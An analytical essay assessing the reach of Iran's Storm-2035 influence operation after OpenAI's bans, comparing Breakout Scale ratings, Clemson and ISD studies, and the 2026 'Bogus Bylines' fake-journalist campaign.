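A ban disrupts an operation most when the operation depends on the model for nearly everything. OpenAI's October report describes one such network, which it called A2Z and which mainly praised the government of Azerbaijan. Its operators used OpenAI's models to write both the biographies and the comments for what were probably hundreds of fake accounts. After OpenAI banned the operators in early June 2024, the accounts it had identified stopped posting until late August. Some then resumed, and a few of their new posts appeared to come from AI models other than OpenAI's.

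Storm-2035 was less exposed to a ban, since its operators had run websites and fake accounts for years without ChatGPT. They also recovered quickly. O'Connor examined four X accounts from OpenAI's June 2025 report that posed as Belfast residents, and found that all four were created on 16 August 2024, the day OpenAI announced the first ban. They look like replacements for the accounts that had just gone down, although O'Connor does not draw that connection.

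The four X accounts were still posting in February 2026, eight months after OpenAI reported banning the ChatGPT users who wrote for them. Only X could close the accounts themselves. The operators must have opened new ChatGPT accounts, switched to another model or gone back to writing the posts themselves. *From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, March 2026) described at least 62 accounts in a network it linked to the IRGC, which posted about many of the same subjects and claimed many of the same false nationalities.

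The bans were more useful as a source of information. The first ban linked the websites to the social media accounts and, through Meta, to the Scottish network of 2021. The second revealed the user who worked for both Storm-2035 and IUVM. OpenAI reported no comparable discovery in June 2025, when the users it caught were writing only for X.

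## How many people the operation reached

Most of Storm-2035's social media posts seem to have reached very few people. OpenAI found that the posts usually got few or no likes in 2024, and a few hundred views and no likes in 2025. The websites' reach is harder to judge because OpenAI published no visitor numbers.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rated the operation on the Breakout Scale, a six-step scale that Ben Nimmo devised before joining the company. Researchers rarely know what the operators of an influence operation wanted to achieve, so it is hard to judge whether they succeeded. Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) that operations be rated by how far their content travels, because other researchers can check this from public posts.

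| Category | How far the content spreads |
|---|---|
| 1 | one community on one platform |
| 2 | one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | mainstream media repeat it |
| 5 | celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

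The scale does not measure how many people read a post. Under its definitions, a post with ten likes and a post with ten thousand can both belong in Category 1 if each stays within one community on one platform.

The Breakout Scale does not measure persuasion. Brookings, the think tank that published it, describes it as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence can only be assessed by comparing what people did with what they would probably have done without the operation. For Storm-2035, this would mean comparing people who saw the posts with similar people who did not. None of the investigators attempted this, and the audiences may have been too small for it to work.

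### OpenAI's ratings

In August 2024, OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 2. The operators used X, Instagram and five websites, but OpenAI found no evidence that real people had picked up their content or shared it widely. Most of the social media posts had few or no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI found no sign that people were sharing the articles on social media.

OpenAI gave the same rating in February 2025 to the users it had caught working for Storm-2035 and IUVM. The X account of one of their sites, Al-Sarira, had 157 followers that January and followed 895 accounts. Its posts typically got fewer than ten likes, shares or comments, if any.

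In June 2025, OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 1. A typical post had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI found no case of real users passing the posts on to a larger audience.

The posts that OpenAI traced in 2025 appeared only on X, which is enough to explain the lower rating, so the rating doesn't show that the audience shrank. If the operators had also put those posts on Instagram, the operation could have moved back up to Category 2 without gaining any readers. OpenAI had found no pickup by real people in 2024 either, and it published no view counts that year to compare with the later ones.

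The ratings are least informative about the websites. OpenAI looked for links to the articles on social media, which would miss readers who came from search engines. Microsoft thought the operators were using SEO tools to attract those readers. Linvill and Warren wrote in September 2024 that the three sites Microsoft had named were not widely viewed or shared on social media, but they gave no figures.

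The number of articles is easier to establish than the number of readers. In *Foreign Malign Election Meddling Persists but Struggles to Gain Traction*, Lesser (2024) counted the sites' election articles in the six weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The counts for the five sites on OpenAI's list add up to at least 103, including 39 on Westland Sun. One Savannah Time article, falsely attributed to former Michigan congressman Mike Rogers, urged readers to make the election "too big to rig". The operators were clearly still working hard, but the counts don't measure how many people read the articles.

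### Clemson's objection

Linvill and Warren, the Clemson University researchers, thought OpenAI had played down what such operations can achieve. They argued against judging a social media operation by how much engagement its median post gets. Most posts fail even in a successful operation, and a few popular ones can bring in a large part of the audience.

Their example was the network of fake British accounts on X that they attributed to the IRGC. It had more than 80 accounts, which had published about 250,000 posts since late 2021 and had nearly 250,000 followers between them. Most of the posts got little engagement, as OpenAI had reported for the accounts it found, but together the posts drew more than 3.2 million likes and more than a million reposts.

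That works out at about 13 likes per post. The most popular post, an image with little text beyond "Retweet if you agree", had 82,000 likes, 17,000 reposts and over a million views. It accounted for less than 3 percent of all the likes. Linvill and Warren thought the engagement came from real users, partly because it had grown slowly along with the network.

They also estimated that the network produced at least 4 percent of the posts on X about Scottish independence in early 2024, four to five times the share of the Scottish National Party's official account. But this compares more than 80 accounts with one, and the share of posts doesn't measure how many people read them.

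The objection to using the median is sound, because OpenAI's statement that most posts got few or no likes would have been just as true of the Scottish network, which got millions of likes. However, OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that real people picked up the content, which it would be unlikely to say if a post had gone viral. The total number of likes or the figures for the most popular post could have settled the question, but OpenAI published neither.

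The Scottish figures may also be a poor guide to Storm-2035's reach. Linvill and Warren studied different accounts, which they connected to the Storm-2035 websites mainly through the Souda Bay story. Some of the unnamed X accounts that OpenAI found in 2024 may also have been in the Scottish network, but outsiders cannot check. Several of the accounts OpenAI found posed as American partisans, and a following among Scottish nationalists would not have helped them much.

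Even in the Scottish network, the operators had trouble interesting their followers in Iran's own concerns. Posts about British politics and Scottish independence got engagement roughly in proportion to their number, though a Scottish nationalist would presumably have liked a post in favour of independence from anyone. The operators also published a great many posts about Gaza, but these got much less engagement, and in some weeks almost none. This may be partly because the followers had come for Scottish politics, since Linvill and Warren only included accounts that posted about independence.

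### The accounts of 2025 and 2026

Two studies published in March 2026 cover the later accounts in more detail. In one of them, O'Connor, an analyst at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, examined the four "Belfast" accounts created on the day of OpenAI's first bans. By 4 February 2026 they had posted 5,405 times, about ten times a day between them.

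The accounts attracted few followers and little engagement. O'Connor reports around a hundred followers per account in one place and a few hundred in another. Either figure is small after almost 18 months. The most popular post, a picture of a protest in Italy, drew 137 replies, reposts and likes. The 5,405 posts together received thousands of interactions, some from journalists, activists and public figures, but even several thousand would average only one or two per post.

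The operation reached few people even though its operators tried to draw on other people's audiences. They put #YaliCapkini, the hashtag of a Turkish drama, on more than 2,000 posts. They also reposted IrishUnity, an account with about 137,000 followers, 120 times, and Mary Lou McDonald, the president of Sinn Féin, 77 times. But reposting a popular account does not show the reposter's own posts to that account's followers. There is no evidence that McDonald or whoever ran IrishUnity knew about the operation.

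The operators also made little use of their best opportunity, Ireland's presidential election in October 2025. The four accounts posted about it only seven times, and five of those were reposts of McDonald. One of the other two called the winner, Catherine Connolly, an "MP", a title that Irish politicians in Dublin do not use.

Murray and Linvill covered a much larger group of at least 62 accounts, including the same four. One set posted in Spanish and claimed to be in Texas, California, Venezuela or Chile, while the other posted in English and claimed to be in Scotland, England or Ireland. The Jerusalem Post, summarizing the study, counted 61 accounts, with 47 on X, nine on Instagram and five on Bluesky. If this was the operation that OpenAI had placed in Category 1 nine months earlier, the number of platforms alone would have qualified it for Category 2.

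The X accounts had published 59,403 original posts. The study called their reach relatively limited, although they had gathered thousands of reposts and potentially reached millions of users. At the 150 to 350 views per post that OpenAI considered typical, the posts would have received between 9 and 21 million views in total. Many of those views would have come from the same people scrolling past post after post without reacting, so a total in the millions is consistent with limited reach.

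Murray and Linvill saw no sign that a language model had written the posts, and took occasional errors as evidence of human authors. But OpenAI had caught ChatGPT users writing for the four Belfast accounts. The operators may have stopped using chatbots by then or edited what the chatbots wrote, or AI-written text may be very hard to recognise in posts this short.

On 28 February 2026, war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel. Within 24 hours, accounts in the network dropped their usual subjects and began posting Iranian messages about the fighting. Some praised Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, as a martyr after his death, and some posted an AI-generated image of a supposedly destroyed American base. Instagram and Bluesky accounts that had long posted about Scotland made the same switch in early March.

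The switch damaged whatever credibility the personas had, since few followers of a young Scottish nationalist would expect her to mourn Khamenei. According to the study, Iran faced an existential threat and used every account it had, including those unlikely to reach Americans or Israelis. That seems right, though having so few followers to lose would also have made the decision easier. Murray and Linvill warned that the accounts could still gain real influence, as the earlier Scottish ones had, if nobody stopped them. X suspended most of the accounts after the study came out.

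### The fake journalists of October 2026

Another Iranian campaign scored much higher on the Breakout Scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, calls it Operation "Bogus Bylines". OpenAI thought it resembled the work of a commercial firm hired to run the campaign and did not attribute it to a specific actor, so there are no grounds for treating it as a later stage of Storm-2035.

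The operators invented at least seven Western journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their articles and the pitches they sent to editors. OpenAI identified almost 100 articles under the false names in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026). The Jerusalem Post found work by one of the invented journalists, "Ericka Feusier", on Eurasia Review and Common Dreams (*OpenAI*, 12 October). The articles OpenAI found date from July 2025 to October 2026, and most were about the war between the United States and Iran.

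OpenAI rated the Bogus Bylines campaign in Category 4 because real media had published its content. Its operators went to outlets that already had readers, including one with nearly two million Facebook followers, while Storm-2035's operators built their own outlets and had to find readers for them.

But the higher rating does not prove that many people read the articles. Johnson notes that they often drew few comments or reactions on social media, and someone who follows an outlet on Facebook will miss most of what it publishes. Two campaigns with the same rating, whether Category 2 or Category 4, can therefore have very different audiences. The better-supported difference is that editors accepted the fake journalists' work, whereas OpenAI found no one outside the operation who had picked up Storm-2035's.

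Both sets of operators used ChatGPT to produce articles in good English, and their ratings differed because of where they published them. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) makes a similar distinction for influence campaigns in general: generative AI can increase their quantity and quality, but whether they affect public opinion remains an open question.

### How much the low reach matters

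Low reach might matter less if the operators were not seeking a mass audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the Breakout Scale works well for operations that need to go viral but poorly for those that can succeed without wide exposure, for example by joining a community and building relationships there. Some of Storm-2035's sites could fit that description. A few thousand readers of Westland Sun around Detroit would have been more useful to Iran than a larger number scattered around the country. Even a site with no regular visitors can be useful as the apparent source of a false story, as Not Our War was in the Souda Bay case.

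Most of the social media work doesn't fit this argument well. The operators asked ChatGPT how to get more likes and shares, and they attached popular hashtags to unrelated posts, so they evidently wanted a wide audience. Nobody has shown that Westland Sun had any readers in Detroit, let alone a few thousand.

Lesser, who works for FDD, warned against overestimating or underestimating the threat from foreign influence operations. He thought researchers had largely exposed them before their posts went viral, and he wanted platforms and the government to take down the known sites and accounts faster. He also asked the government to publish figures or estimates of reach whenever it discloses an operation. The proposal to publish reach is the stronger one. Exposure may well have kept some operations small, but it doesn't explain well why EvenPolitics still had no visible following in August 2024,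 after almost four years of publishing.

Nima Shirazi was more worried about exaggeration. *Will the Real Disinfo Threat Please Stand Up* (Shirazi, 2024) attacked the *New York Times* article that had called Iran a top disinformation threat that September. Shirazi objected mainly to a single sentence reporting that Iranian operatives had posed as students and given money to stoke the campus protests against the war in Gaza. The newspaper attributed this to American intelligence assessments but gave no evidence. Shirazi argued that such claims make real protesters look like Iranian stooges, and that the article ignored Israel's covert campaign aimed at members of Congress, which the newspaper had reported in June.

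Shirazi's essay is about the harm that alarm can do. It does not discuss Storm-2035 by name or give any figures on reach, so it is not evidence that the network was harmless. In one of its examples, Houston mayor John Whitmire said in August 2024 that intelligence reports suggested Iran was paying the pro-Palestinian protesters who kept coming to his house. Whitmire was pushing at the time for a ban on protests near targeted homes. When Houston Public Media asked for the reports, the city replied that it had no such documents.

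The operators had reasons to welcome alarm about their work. One had already tried to use Microsoft's exposure of the network as proof of its impact, and OpenAI found that the people behind Bogus Bylines also used dubious methods to exaggerate their effectiveness.
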